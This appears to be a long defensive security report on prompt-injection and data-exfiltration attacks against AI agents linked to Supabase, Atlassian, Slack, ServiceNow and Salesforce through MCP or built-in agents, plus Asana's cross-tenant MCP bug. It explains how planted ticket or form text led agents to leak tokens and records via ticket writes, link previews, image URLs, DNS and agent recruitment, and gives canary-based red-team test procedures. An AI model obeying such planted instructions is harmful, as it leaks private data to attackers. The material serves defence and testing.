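**Limiting the server to one project** protects the developer's other projects. It doesn't protect the tokens in this case, because they are in the same database as the tickets. The limit would protect them if the company moved them to a separate project, but the company would then have to change its application.

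**Switching off the database tool group** stops the agent from running the SQL that reads the tokens, but it also stops the agent from listing the tickets. Turning off groups that a job doesn't need still removes other ways to send data out or cause damage. But even with the database group off, an agent can run SQL if it has access to the newer notebooks group, which Supabase enables by default on connections that support it. Notebooks contain saved SQL queries, which anyone with access to the project can write.

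**Warnings around query results** tell the model not to follow instructions that appear in the data. Supabase tested them on less capable models, which are easier to mislead, and also experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. Its September 2025 reply listed these measures under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong" and said they "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". Research on similar defences supports this. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work in which attackers defeated twelve recent defences by adapting their text. One of the twelve, spotlighting, also marks untrusted content so that the model will not take instructions from it.

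**Manual approval** could have stopped the attack at the second operation, because a developer who asked for a list of tickets has good reason to refuse a query on a table of secret keys. Supabase recommends keeping approval on, but developers may tire of reviewing queries and approve them without reading closely. Supabase also warns that an attacker may push the revealing part of a query off the screen.

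The protection an approval step gives depends on what the developer approves. Dongol compares two versions of an agent that needs its user's permission to send a message. In the first, the user approves the next message whatever its contents, so an injected instruction can use that approval to send private data. In the second, the user approves the exact text, and the agent can send only that. An attacker who sees just the messages then learns nothing extra, although one who can also time the agent's steps may learn whether the secret matches the approved text. Dongol's computer-checked proofs of these results cover agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted content. Cursor's agent chooses its calls as it goes, so they don't cover it, but the distinction still applies. A developer who clicks "always allow" for `execute_sql` has approved every statement that the database role can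 run.

The newer confirmation prompts come from the MCP server and are separate from the client's own approval. When the server detects destructive SQL, it pauses the call and shows the user a confirmation form. Reading the token table isn't destructive, so it would not trigger the prompt. The insert probably wouldn't either, because Supabase's similar form for notebooks counts statements that modify data separately from destructive ones. If the client can't display forms, the SQL runs without this confirmation. Some clients can answer the forms automatically, and a developer can turn them off for chosen tools. Supabase calls the prompts a guardrail and says they don't guarantee human review.

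The notebook version is stricter. It shows a confirmation form before running any selected database query that goes beyond a plain read, and it blocks the query if the client can't display the form. However, a read that calls a function which writes data still runs without a prompt.

A narrower role is the most reliable protection for the tokens. If the agent's role has a grant on the ticket tables only, Postgres rejects the second operation regardless of what the ticket contains. An agent whose role can read every ticket and post replies could still copy one customer's messages into another's ticket. Row-level policies can prevent that if the role is subject to them and the agent works on one customer's tickets at a time.

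*MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the setup instructions of 254 public database MCP servers with their code. In 207 (81.5%), the instructions called for more authority than the operations in the code required. Forty-seven explicitly called for root, superuser or all privileges, although the code for 31 of those contained only reads and inserts. The comparison leaves out queries that users configure at runtime, so a server that runs whatever SQL a model writes may need more authority than its code shows.

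Ma and colleagues call giving each server its own database account with minimal permissions a strong baseline. They also built a program that runs on the database's machine and identifies which MCP server sent each statement. It classifies statements as reading, writing or administration, and blocks any that exceed the server's limit. With a read-only limit, the program would block the insert in General Analysis's demonstration but still let the agent read the tokens, because it treats reading a token the same as reading a ticket. The researchers rely on the database's own permissions to control which tables each server can access.

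The configuration options for Supabase's hosted server include a read-only mode but no other choice of database role. A developer who wants a narrower role has to use something else, such as an MCP server that accepts an ordinary database login. Supabase also offers a separate server that connects an application's own users through its web API. In its 2025 plans, Supabase described that server as a way to reuse existing permissions and row-level policies.

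### Keeping agents away from production data

Supabase's main advice in September 2025 was never to connect an AI agent directly to production data, the live records of real customers. It recommended using development databases, staging copies, or data with the sensitive details removed. All three operations could still succeed there, but the attacker would receive fake tokens.

This protection depends on what the development database contains. A full copy of production with working tokens is as dangerous as the original. Supabase's server has a branching tool that creates a development database from the production project's migrations (the recorded changes to its structure), so a developer can reproduce the tables and fill them with test data.

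The advice also conflicts with how people use the product. Supabase acknowledged that "vibe coders", who build software mainly by instructing an AI, often work directly on a production database because they have never set up another one. In the demonstration, the developer wanted to see customers' latest tickets, which a development database would not have.

In May 2026, Supabase's documentation still told users not to connect the server to production and described it as designed only for development and testing. By November, the documentation allowed a production connection when a task requires evidence from production. In that case, Supabase advises users to limit the server to one project, turn on read-only mode, restrict the tool groups and write the narrowest query that will answer the question. Unattended monitoring routines can't ask for approval during each run, so Supabase recommends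 giving them read-only tools and having them stop and report if a change appears necessary.

The new advice is more realistic, but it makes the remaining controls more important. A misled agent does no harm by reading a table of invented tokens, but the same read on a production database puts real secrets into the model's input. Read-only mode doesn't prevent this if the role has permission to read the table.

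In its September 2025 reply, Supabase said it had never offered a hosted MCP server but planned to. It now runs one, and developers sign in through a browser instead of creating a personal access token. Supabase can therefore update the protections for everyone who uses the hosted server without waiting for each developer to install a new version.

Users who create a token for automated jobs can limit it to one project and to the permissions their tools need. However, an application a developer registers by hand still has to request write access to every available scope. These permissions apply to projects and tools, so they don't replace a restricted database role.

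Supabase's own AI assistant has also had an enforcement failure. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8* (2026) describes how a user could send the assistant the name of one organization and a project belonging to another. The server checked whether the first organization had consented to share data with an AI model, then applied that setting to the second organization's project. Data from the project could then go to OpenAI, the model's provider, even though the second organization had turned sharing off. The suggested fix is to have the server identify the owner from the project itself.

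### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Supabase recommends that companies running the whole system, including the language model, use CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design from Google DeepMind. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains its parts. A planning model sees the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes a short program of the steps to take. A second, quarantined model extracts information from the untrusted content but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and makes the tool calls.

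If the developer asks for a summary of the latest tickets, the planning model writes a program that fetches the tickets, has the quarantined model summarize each one, and displays the results. The attacker's text reaches only the quarantined model. The text might cause a false summary, but it can't add a step that reads the token table, because the program is already written.

Separating the models is not enough when the plan includes replying to the customer, because an attacker might corrupt the information that goes into the reply. CaMeL therefore records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the developer's security policies. If a reply contained a token that only the company may read, a suitable policy would stop the interpreter from posting the reply in the customer's ticket.

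Someone has to write those policies, and the interpreter applies them to each call only as it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that a plan may therefore run for a long time before the interpreter rejects a late step. They extend CaMeL to check the whole plan before running it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, whose features make it hard to guarantee where information can flow. The paper proposes a simpler, special-purpose language instead.

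CaMeL is also less suited to jobs where a developer tells an agent to do whatever the latest ticket requires, because the planning model can't write the steps without knowing what the ticket says. And a developer who uses an off-the-shelf editor such as Cursor can't rearrange its models to implement CaMeL.

A simpler measure is to take tools away once the agent has read something untrusted. Dongol proves that this prevents injected instructions from adding leaks to those the task already involves, provided that each injection triggers a single call and the agent never gets the tools back. Any tool that an injection could use must be gone by the first untrusted read, because the model may act at any point afterwards. In the Supabase case, the agent would lose `execute_sql` as soon as it fetched the tickets. It could still summarize them, but it couldn't look up the customer's account or post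 a reply.

### Testing an agent that connects to a database

The tester needs a project with invented data, a customer account, and the same client, server and settings that developers use every day.

The tester first checks which database role the agent is using. The tester has the agent run a query through the MCP server that returns `current_user`, then looks up that name in `pg_roles`, the Postgres list of roles. The columns `rolbypassrls` and `rolsuper` show whether the role is exempt from row-level security. The tester should repeat the check in read-only mode, because the server switches to another role there.

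The database role can also differ between installations. Supabase has announced that its Studio dashboard will connect as `postgres` instead of the more powerful `supabase_admin` in self-hosted installations, but `postgres` on Supabase is still exempt from row-level rules.

Next, the tester compares the agent's role with that of the person making the request. In General Analysis's demonstration, this comparison would have shown no problem, because the developer was entitled to see everything. The comparison is more revealing when support workers use the agent, because if it can read a table that a worker can't, the worker can get the data just by asking, without any planted text. The tester should also compare the agent's role with that of whoever writes the content the agent reads, because a successful injection could expose any data that the agent can read and the writer can't.

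The tester runs the same read on each table under each role. Supabase's own tests switch roles with the command `set local role`. A missing grant produces error 42501, whereas a policy that hides rows returns fewer rows or none. An empty result could also mean that the table is empty, so the tester should first confirm as an administrator that the row exists. The tester should also check views, which are saved queries that behave like tables, because by default they run with their creator's privileges and can reveal rows that the policies hide.

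The tester then plants a different canary record in each of three places: the token table, another customer's ticket, and a second project in the same account. Reads under the customer's role and the support worker's role should confirm that neither can see the token canary. After that:

1. As the customer, file a ticket through the public form that in effect asks for the contents of the token table.
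2. As the developer, ask the agent for the latest tickets, and log every SQL statement and every call to other connected tools.
3. As the customer, reload the ticket and look for the canaries, including reworded or encoded versions.

If a canary from the token table appears in the ticket, the test has reproduced General Analysis's result. If the agent read the token table but posted nothing in the ticket, the tester should check the log for other ways the data could have leaked. The canary from the other customer's ticket shows whether the agent mixes customers' data even when it doesn't read the tokens.

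Finally, as in the GitHub test, the developer asks the agent directly to read each canary and post it in the ticket. If the agent can reach the canary in the second project, the project limit isn't working. The tester should repeat the request with the database tools off and the notebook tools on, because the agent may still be able to run SQL through the notebook tools, and a reviewer who checks only the database setting would assume it can't.

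## Atlassian, Slack, ServiceNow and Salesforce: outsiders' text acted on with insiders' permissions

The Supabase attack needed only a support form and an employee's agent that read what came through it. Many business products now have both. In 2025 researchers demonstrated similar attacks involving four of them. In each, an agent read an outsider's text and then used access that the outsider did not have. How the text got in, how data got out, and which fixes would have worked differed by product.

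None of the four original accounts reports a customer who lost data. The attacks on Atlassian and Slack went through MCP servers. ServiceNow and Salesforce build agents into their own products, and the attacks there didn't involve an MCP server.

### Atlassian: a support ticket processed with an engineer's access

Atlassian sells Jira Service Management, a help desk where customers and partners file tickets through a web portal, and Confluence, where companies keep internal documents. In May 2025, Atlassian released a remote MCP server for its products. The following month, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) of the network security company Cato Networks showed in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* how an outsider could get internal data through the server.

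Their attacker had access only to the portal and filed a ticket that contained instructions. A support engineer then handled the ticket using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which was connected to Atlassian's MCP server. The agent followed the instructions, read internal data and wrote it into the ticket, where the attacker could see it without ever connecting to the server.

The data came from a tenant the engineer worked in, so this was a flow failure, not a mix-up between two customers. As in the Supabase demonstration, the ticket carried the attacker's instructions in and the data out.

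Waizel and colleagues used a Google search for public Atlassian service portals to suggest how many companies an attacker could target. Outsiders can file tickets through these portals, but the search can't show whether the staff behind them use an agent, so it doesn't measure how many companies are vulnerable.

They also describe a longer attack that they did not carry out. An intruder takes over a partner's email account and files a request containing instructions. A product manager answers the request with an AI template, and the agent adds a comment to every open Jira issue. The comment links to a fake Confluence page, which infects the computer of an engineer who opens it with malware. This last step is the least convincing, because they don't explain how opening a page would install anything. The lethal trifecta test would miss this attack, because the agent sends no data out.

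The closest Atlassian has come to a public response is an undated note to customers. In it, Atlassian calls the use of MCP clients "a customer-elected action" and advises companies to give agents minimal access, require approval before any change, vet the source of each tool and log what agents do. The note lists prompt injection as a risk but doesn't mention Cato or announce a change to the server. Willison could not tell whether Atlassian had fixed anything and found it hard to see what it could fix, since the server supplied the whole trifecta by itself.

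Cato recommends blocking remote tool calls that create, add or edit, or raising an alert when one occurs, and it sells a product that enforces such rules. Blocking these calls would have kept the data out of the ticket, but it would also stop the agent from answering anyone. Willison suggested a narrower rule that requires a person to confirm any reply an attacker might see. The agent could then still write notes that only staff can read.

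### Slack: a link preview that carried data out of a private channel

Anthropic introduced MCP with example servers, including one that lets an agent read and post Slack messages. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic's Slack MCP Server Vulnerable to Data Exfiltration* describes how data could leak through that server even if outsiders couldn't open the channel where the agent posted. This case is separate from the 2024 demonstration against Slack's own AI assistant.

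When a message contains a link, Slack's servers visit the address to build a preview, a process Slack calls unfurling. Anthropic's MCP server did not switch this off, so an agent could send data to a website's owner by posting a link to the site with the data in the address.

In one demonstration, the researcher had Claude Desktop summarize a document and post the summary for a team. Instructions in the document led the agent to read the latest message in another channel, add it to the end of a link, and post the link in a private channel. Slack requested the linked page without anyone clicking on anything, and the researcher's web server received the message as part of the request.

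In another, Claude Code read a source file that contained instructions in invisible characters. It opened the developer's `.env` file, which holds settings and secrets, and posted a link that included an API key. Data in image links leaked several times because three Slack programs requested them.

A user can configure this server to post in just one private channel. Even when this limit works as designed, it controls only who can read the message in Slack, and the preview request still goes to the attacker's server. A user relying on the limit might reasonably let the agent post without approval, since the worst outcome seems to be an odd message among colleagues.

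This is a flow failure by the test used for the earlier cases, because the server carried out only calls it should have carried out. Its developer could still have closed the leak in code, with little inconvenience to users. Two settings in the functions that post and reply turn off Slack's link and media previews, and the researcher saw no more preview requests with them in place. The agent would still follow the document's instructions, though, and a colleague who clicked the link would send the data.

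The researcher reported the problem on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the server two days later, perhaps for unrelated reasons, and did not patch it. At the time, people were downloading it more than 14,000 times a week. Embrace The Red infers that there may be tens of thousands of vulnerable installations, but the estimate is loose because automated systems can download the same package repeatedly.

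The severity is also open to dispute. NIST's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, shows a score of 9.3 out of 10 from the security company VulnCheck and none from NIST. The researcher who found the flaw gave it 7.5. VulnCheck assumed that the attack needs no special conditions and no action by the user, but in practice the danger depends on what else the user has connected.

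### ServiceNow: a limited agent that recruited a more capable one

Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle IT requests. Its AI features, called Now Assist, include agents that can pass work to each other. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the software security company AppOmni, used this ability to get around the limits of a single agent. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in November 2025.

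Costello set up two ready-made agents that only an administrator could use. One reads incident tickets and categorizes them. The other can read, create and update records in any table derived from ServiceNow's task table. Costello also created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. AppOmni's account gives this sequence:

1. The low-privileged user files a ticket. Its description contains instructions to copy the text of a protected ticket into this one, with the help of other agents if necessary.
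2. The administrator has the categorizing agent process the new ticket.
3. That agent lacks the tools to do the copying, so the Orchestrator, the component that matches tasks to agents, finds the record-management agent.
4. The record-management agent reads the protected ticket and writes its text into the new one.
5. The low-privileged user opens their own ticket and reads the protected text.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role. Where outgoing email was set up, the agents could also email data out.

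The record-management agent added tools but no permissions. By default, Now Assist agents act as the person who started the task, so both agents had the administrator's access from the beginning. If a junior employee had started the same task, ServiceNow should have refused to open a ticket that the employee couldn't read.

Three defaults made the handover possible. The language models ServiceNow offers for these agents support the discovery of other agents. Agents deployed to the same virtual assistant automatically join one team. ServiceNow also marks each agent as discoverable when a company publishes it. AppOmni says most administrators don't know about the components that do the matching.

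ServiceNow told Costello that the product was behaving as intended and updated its documentation. Costello accepted that this was not a bug in the AI, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" in comments to The Hacker News. Customers therefore have to change the settings themselves.

Costello advises them to use ServiceNow's supervised mode, in which a person approves each action, for any tool that changes records or sends email. These attacks can still succeed in that mode, because an administrator can approve an action without reading it closely. AppOmni therefore goes too far in claiming that they succeed only when tools run without supervision. One system property, when on, also makes supervised tools run without approval. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists it as off by default, but a company may have switched it on.

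AppOmni also recommends putting agents into separate teams by task, which would have kept the categorizing agent away from the record-management agent. The separation would not protect a team whose job includes both reading tickets and updating them. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the problem, because on 19 November 2025 it announced a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents for such attacks.

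ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes an arrangement that could be riskier than the default. When an agent needs more access than the people who use it, a company can have it run as an "AI user", a separate identity with fixed roles. If that agent calls another, ServiceNow checks the call against the calling agent's identity, not that of the person who started the chain. A junior employee could then use a powerful agent to reach other agents that they aren't allowed to start directly, without anyone planting text. ServiceNow's role masking, which narrows the roles an agent may use, has no effect on AI users.

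### Salesforce: a public form and an expired domain

Companies use Salesforce's software to keep records of customers and sales. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's website and saves each submission as a lead, the record of a possible customer. Anyone on the internet can therefore write text that Agentforce, Salesforce's system of AI agents, may later read. On 25 September 2025, the AI security company Noma Security published an attack that used this route and named it ForcedLeak. Nytro (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, reposted the company's account in full.

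Noma put its instructions in the form's description field, which holds 42,000 characters, because the name, company and email fields hold 80 at most. An employee then asked Agentforce to check the lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. The agent collected the email addresses of the leads in the system and put them in the URL of an image it added to its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the email addresses to Noma's server.

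Noma presents the employee's request as ordinary business. The request is plausible, but it helped the attacker by telling the agent to answer whatever the stranger had written. Noma's account doesn't show whether the attack would also have worked if the employee had only asked for a summary.

Salesforce defended against such images with a content security policy, which lists the only domains from which the browser may load a page's images. But one domain on Salesforce's list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. Because the domain was still on the list, the browser correctly allowed images from it. The list also permitted images from any address under Amazon's cloud domain, where anyone can rent space, so an attacker might not have needed the expired domain.

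Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. In August, Salesforce began requiring a person's confirmation before Agentforce updated a contact, created a case, cancelled an order or reset a password, according to its *Security Advisories*. The advisories cite prompt injection but don't mention Noma. These confirmations would not have stopped ForcedLeak, which only required the agent to look up leads and write an answer.

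The main fix came on 8 September, when Salesforce began blocking agents from sending output to URLs outside a trusted list. It also took back the expired domain. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed. Each company must therefore maintain its own list, and the domains on it can expire too.

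In September 2026, the security company Zenity described SalesBleed, an attack that began with the same web form and got past the new defence. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent leaked company names and deal sizes through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find the server behind a domain name. An attacker who runs the name server for a domain can see the names that computers look up there, so data written into such a name can leak even if the browser never loads a page. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce fixed it on 18 August. The 2025 and 2026 fixes each blocked a way to leak data, but neither was meant to stop an agent from obeying text in a lead.

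### How the four attacks compare

| Product | Where the outsider wrote | Access the agent used | How the data got out | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian | Support ticket | The support engineer's | The agent wrote it into the ticket | General advice to customers |
| Slack, through Anthropic's server | Document or source file | The Slack app's and the user's | Slack previewed a link | Anthropic archived the server without a patch |
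| ServiceNow | Ticket description | The administrator's | A recruited agent wrote it into the ticket | Called the behaviour intended and updated the documentation |
| Salesforce | Public enquiry form | Agentforce's access to leads | The browser loaded an image | Limited output to trusted URLs and recovered the domain |

A person's chance of catching a leak by approving tool calls depends on how the data leaves. In the Atlassian and ServiceNow attacks, the data leaked through a change to a ticket, and an employee who read the new text could have refused it. In the Slack attack, the employee would have seen an ordinary message to a permitted channel, with a link in it. In the Salesforce attack, the data left when the agent's answer appeared on the screen, so there was no final tool call to refuse.

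### What a list of tools leaves out

These attacks used three things that a reviewer can miss when applying the lethal trifecta test to a list of tools.

**Fields that an outsider can write.** A lead is a record in the company's own database, but a stranger may have written its description. The reviewer has to note who can write each field of a record, including partners, low-privileged employees and anyone who wrote a document or code that staff give to the agent. Short fields should be included. Noma rejected them because its instructions were too long to fit, but another attack may need fewer words. Old records also matter, because planted text can stay in a database until someone asks about it. Noma advised Salesforce's customers to search their existing leads for suspicious submissions.

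Software loads link previews and images automatically. These requests, and the DNS lookups that precede them, can carry data out without appearing in a log of tool calls. The controls that can block a request depend on which computer makes it. An employee's browser loads the image in an Agentforce answer, so a browser policy can block it. Slack's own servers fetch link previews, so those requests don't pass through the company's firewall. If the defence is a list of permitted domains, the reviewer should check who owns each domain, when its registration expires and whether strangers can rent space under it.

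**Agents that other agents can call.** ServiceNow's categorizing agent could not copy text between tickets by itself, but it could once it shared a team with the record-management agent. For each agent, the reviewer should list every other agent it can call, directly or through others, and apply the trifecta test to the whole group's tools together. The list should also show the identity under which each agent runs.

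### One test for each list

The tester fills in each field as an outsider would, with a harmless instruction to end the reply with a code word that is different for each field. The tester then uses an employee's account to make everyday requests, such as asking for a summary of the record or a draft answer. The log of the model's input shows which code words reached the model, and the replies show which instructions it followed. A field whose text reached the model stays on the list even if the model ignored the instruction.

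The test for automatic fetches needs a domain the tester owns, with logs of web requests and DNS lookups. The tester directly tells the agent to write a page link and an image link to that domain everywhere it can write, including chat channels, tickets, email drafts and its own replies. Each link has a different random string in the domain name and another in the rest of the address. A colleague then opens each message without clicking on anything. If either string shows up in the logs, data can leak through that place. A DNS lookup counts even if no web request follows. If nothing shows up, the tester should visit one of the addresses by hand to check that the logs work.

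To test agents that call each other, the tester puts a canary in a protected record and asks the most limited agent to copy it into a ticket that a low-privileged account can read. The tester first makes this request as an employee who is allowed to read both records. If the copy appears, the tester checks the log for which agent made it and under which identity. The tester then repeats the request from the low-privileged account, if that account can start the agent. If the canary is copied this time, an agent in the chain has more access than the person who started it. The tester then moves the agents into separate teams, repeats both requests, and checks in the log that the platform found no agent to call.

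## Asana: one organization's data shown to another

For up to five weeks in 2025, a bug in the MCP server of Asana, the work-tracking service, could have given one company's data to people at another company who were also using the server. Unlike the attacks described so far, in which an outsider planted text and an agent acted on it, this bug could expose data without anyone deceiving a model, and the server's users were real customers.

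### From launch to restart

Asana described the incident in an email to customers, which the security company UpGuard (2025) quotes at length. IsDown's *MCP Maintenance* (2025) reproduces the public status notices Asana posted during the same period.

| Date in 2025 | What Asana did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Released the MCP server | UpGuard |
| 4 June | Found the bug and took the server offline | UpGuard |
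| 5 June | Posted a notice that the server was undergoing maintenance | IsDown |
| 16 June | Emailed customers and first mentioned a bug on its status page | UpGuard, IsDown |
| 17 June | Brought the server back | IsDown |

The sources differ by a day on the date of the shutdown. Levy, in *Asana's MCP Bug Wasn't Unique*, gives 5 June, the day of the first status notice. Asana's email gives 4 June and is the better evidence.

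The start of the exposure is less certain. UpGuard wrote that the bug "appears" to date from the first release, but BeyondMachines' *Asana reports logic flaw in AI integration feature exposing customer data* states this as fact. If a later update introduced the bug, the exposure was shorter than the 34 days between launch and discovery.

Customers learned of the problem 12 days after Asana found it. Until then, the status page gave them no reason to check their data. Shutting down the server had stopped further exposure, but it couldn't remove data that had already reached someone else's AI assistant. When the server returned, Asana required customers to reconnect manually so that each could decide when.

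Asana told the news site BleepingComputer that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. That is under 1% of its more than 130,000 paying customers. But UpGuard reports that Asana notified every customer with a user on the MCP server, so the figure may count all customers who had tried the server. Asana has not published how many customers' data reached another company.

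### Whose permissions limited the exposure

Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025) lists the data at risk as task details, project metadata, team information, comments and discussions, and uploaded files. For many companies, this would include information about unannounced products and internal disagreements.

In its email, as quoted by the trade publication CSO, Asana said that other MCP users could have seen information within the "Asana objects of the MCP user's permissions". This describes a limit on the exposure, but it is hard to interpret because Asana didn't specify which user it meant.

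If the limit was the viewer's own permissions, there would normally have been no leak to report. A designer at one company, for example, would normally have no permission to see data from an accountant's company, even if both people had connected an AI assistant to Asana. BeyondMachines nevertheless interprets the limit this way, while also warning that competitors might have seen the data.

The phrase makes sense if it refers to the accountant's permissions. The designer could then have received anything the accountant could open, but no other data from the accountant's company. Palo Alto Networks' *The MCP Wake-Up Call* likewise describes the exposure as limited to what the affected users could access. This interpretation also fits Asana's offer to give each customer a list of its own users whose data others might have read.

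If this interpretation is right, the damage depended on how much the connected user could access. An administrator might have exposed most of the company's work, while a contractor with one project would have exposed little. Palo Alto Networks adds that the connected account might belong to an automated process, which security staff may not know about.

### A cause that Asana never published

Asana told customers that the incident did not result from a hack or malicious activity. UpGuard found no indication that attackers had exploited the bug or that anyone had viewed another company's data. These statements are better evidence that nobody acted maliciously than that nobody saw another company's data, because a person who asks an assistant for a summary may not notice that one item came from another company, or may notice and not report it.

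Asana promised to make a formal report on the incident available on request. It has not published that report or the faulty code, though some customers may have received the report privately. Its filings with the US financial regulator add little. In its report for the quarter ending 31 July 2025, Asana attributed the exposure to "a flaw in the implementation of our Model Context Protocol feature", and it repeated that sentence in its annual report of March 2026.

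Asana has been more open about a less sensitive failure of the same server. On 18 November 2025, an outage at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare disrupted the server for three hours. Asana (2025) published an explanation within three days, naming the storage service that had failed and estimating that about 100 users were affected.

Asana called the June incident a bug in its code, so it can be classified as an enforcement failure, but the public information is not enough to identify the programming mistake.

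Some accounts name a cause anyway. Adversa AI's *Asana AI Incident* attributes the exposure to cached responses, or stored copies of earlier answers, and to long-lived connections with poor session handling. It claims the server did not check which organization the cached responses belonged to. Adversa AI, which sells AI security services, cites no evidence from Asana for either explanation.

The second explanation resembles a remark to CSO by the consultant Kellman Meghu, who criticized MCP servers in general for using long-lived connections that are hard to monitor. Meghu did not claim to have examined Asana's code. Adversa AI's account also lists Spotify, Uber and Airbnb among the affected companies, but TechRadar names them only as reported customers of Asana.

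Both explanations are technically plausible. Researchers have since reported faults in other MCP software that send responses to the wrong caller, but those are not evidence about the fault in Asana's server.

Levy draws a different lesson, that companies give agents powerful tools without giving them their own identities. Separate identities would make it easier to see which agent made a request. But they wouldn't by themselves prevent this kind of failure, because a server can identify an agent correctly and still send it another company's data.

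### Why customers could do little

The server ran on Asana's systems, so customers couldn't inspect its code, and they couldn't have found the flaw by checking their own settings. A company that had restricted every project to the right employees could still have had its data exposed, because the server failed to keep different companies' data separate.

The defences against planted text would not have helped. An employee asked to approve a search of their own tasks would have had no reason to refuse. If the result then went to a different company, the employee would not have seen that happen.

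Customers also depended on Asana to find out what had happened, because they had to request logs and a list of their affected users through a form. Asana offers an audit log that customers can read themselves, but according to its *Audit log API*, access is limited to its most expensive plans and to Enterprise customers who buy a compliance add-on. Asana keeps each event for 90 days, according to *Audit log events*. Even a complete log of one customer's activity might not reveal a leak, because the evidence could be in the response to another customer's request.

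Asana's email advised customers to check what they had recently accessed through the server and "immediately delete any data that does not belong to your organization". Each company therefore had to rely on other customers to find and delete its data, and immediate deletion risked destroying evidence. It would be better to record when the data arrived and which request produced it, report this to Asana, and then delete every copy, including those in chat histories and AI-written summaries.

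Customers could choose only whether to connect to the server. Asana's *MCP Server* described it as an experimental beta tool, provided "as is", in which they might encounter bugs. Few readers would take this warning to mean that another company might see their files.

### What a buyer can demand before connecting

A buyer should first ask how the server determines which organization a request belongs to, and how the vendor tests this. The second version of Asana's server shows what a useful answer might include. The *MCP Tools Reference* explains that each access token now covers one workspace, the area that holds an organization's projects, and that a user who needs two workspaces must open two sessions. In the first version, the model had to supply the workspace as an argument to many tools.

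The new design removes one value that a model could get wrong. But Asana has not linked the change to the 2025 bug, and the server's code must still apply the token's limit on every lookup. The buyer should therefore ask for both a description of the design and test results, including tests in which several organizations used the server at once.

Atlassian now records every call to its MCP tools in the customer's own audit log, including the tool, the action and the user, according to its *MCP tool invocations now in audit logs*. A buyer can ask other vendors for the same. The vendor should also record which organization owns each item it returns, so that it can search for every response that went to the wrong customer.

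Adversa AI recommends contracts that require vendors to disclose AI incidents within 24 hours. The 24 hours should start when the vendor suspects an exposure, since confirming one can take weeks. The first notice would probably be vague, but it would prompt customers to save their logs and chat histories before anyone deletes them. The contract should also require a written explanation of the cause and cover beta features, which vendors may otherwise offer without any guarantee.

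Asana lets customers on two of its top plans allow or block MCP clients themselves. Customers on other plans had to ask Asana's support staff to block the beta server. Before connecting, a buyer should find out whether its own administrator can cut off access, and whether access stays off until that administrator restores it. Asana set a good precedent in June 2025 by making customers reconnect manually.

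Small customers usually have to accept a vendor's standard terms, but they can limit what they put at risk. Asana's current server has no permission scopes, and Asana says each authorization covers every tool, including any added later. A customer therefore can't issue a token that only reads tasks, but it can connect an account that belongs to only a few projects. That would limit the damage if a future bug exposed whatever the connected user could open.

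### The two-organization test

A buyer can test a shared service without seeing its code. The buyer needs two organizations on the service, here called A and B, with a separate user account in each. The vendor should agree to the test first, because the test sends many requests to a system other customers are using.

A script should make the tool calls directly, since a model might vary its requests or leave a stray record out of its summary. The script should keep the two accounts' credentials and connections separate, so that it can't cause a mix-up of its own. The test then runs as follows:

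1. Confirm that each account belongs only to its own organization. On Asana's server, the `get_me` tool lists an account's memberships.
2. Create projects and tasks with the same names in both organizations. Add a different canary record to each kind of content, such as a task description, a comment and an uploaded file. Each canary should identify its organization and location.
3. Check that each account can find its own canaries. If it can't, later results with no leak mean nothing.
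4. Send the same request from A, then B, then A again, and repeat this many times with each tool that reads data.
5. Send the same request from both accounts at once. Vary the timing by a few milliseconds, and mix slow searches with quick lookups.
6. Search every response to A for B's canaries, and every response to B for A's. Include error messages, later pages of results and the contents of downloaded files.

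Alternating requests can reveal data left over from the previous caller, and simultaneous requests can reveal responses that the server swaps while handling both. The identical names let both accounts send exactly the same search. A server that stored answers by search term alone might then give A's answer to B, a mistake that different search terms would never expose.

The script should also check the ID of every returned item against a list of the items the tester created, because a bug could return a third company's data, which would contain neither canary. If that happens, the tester should stop, report it to the vendor and avoid reading or copying more than the report requires.

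Two more checks test for simpler mistakes. In the first, A requests one of B's tasks by its ID, and the server should refuse. The second uses another account that belongs to both organizations. On a server like Asana's, where a token covers one workspace, a session for A should never return B's canary, even though the user could open that record in a session for B.

If one of B's canaries appears in a response to A's original account, enforcement has failed, provided that nobody has shared the record and the script has kept the accounts apart. A clean result is harder to interpret. If a fault occurs independently on each attempt with probability *p*, the chance of missing it in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean attempts make a fault rate above about one in a thousand unlikely under those conditions. They are only weak evidence against a fault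 that appears only under heavier traffic, or only between customers whose data is on the same machine. The buyer should repeat the test after each new release of the server, and ask the vendor to run it internally with many more organizations.

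## Servers that lose track of who is calling

Asana never published the faulty code behind its 2025 incident, but in 2026 the maintainers of other MCP software explained in detail how their servers could respond to, or act for, the wrong person. Of the five faults below, one was in GitHub's server and four were in the protocol's official software kits. Developers use these kits to build their own servers, so one mistake could spread to many products. All five faults are enforcement failures. The published accounts include no reports of victims.

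### Two requests with the same number

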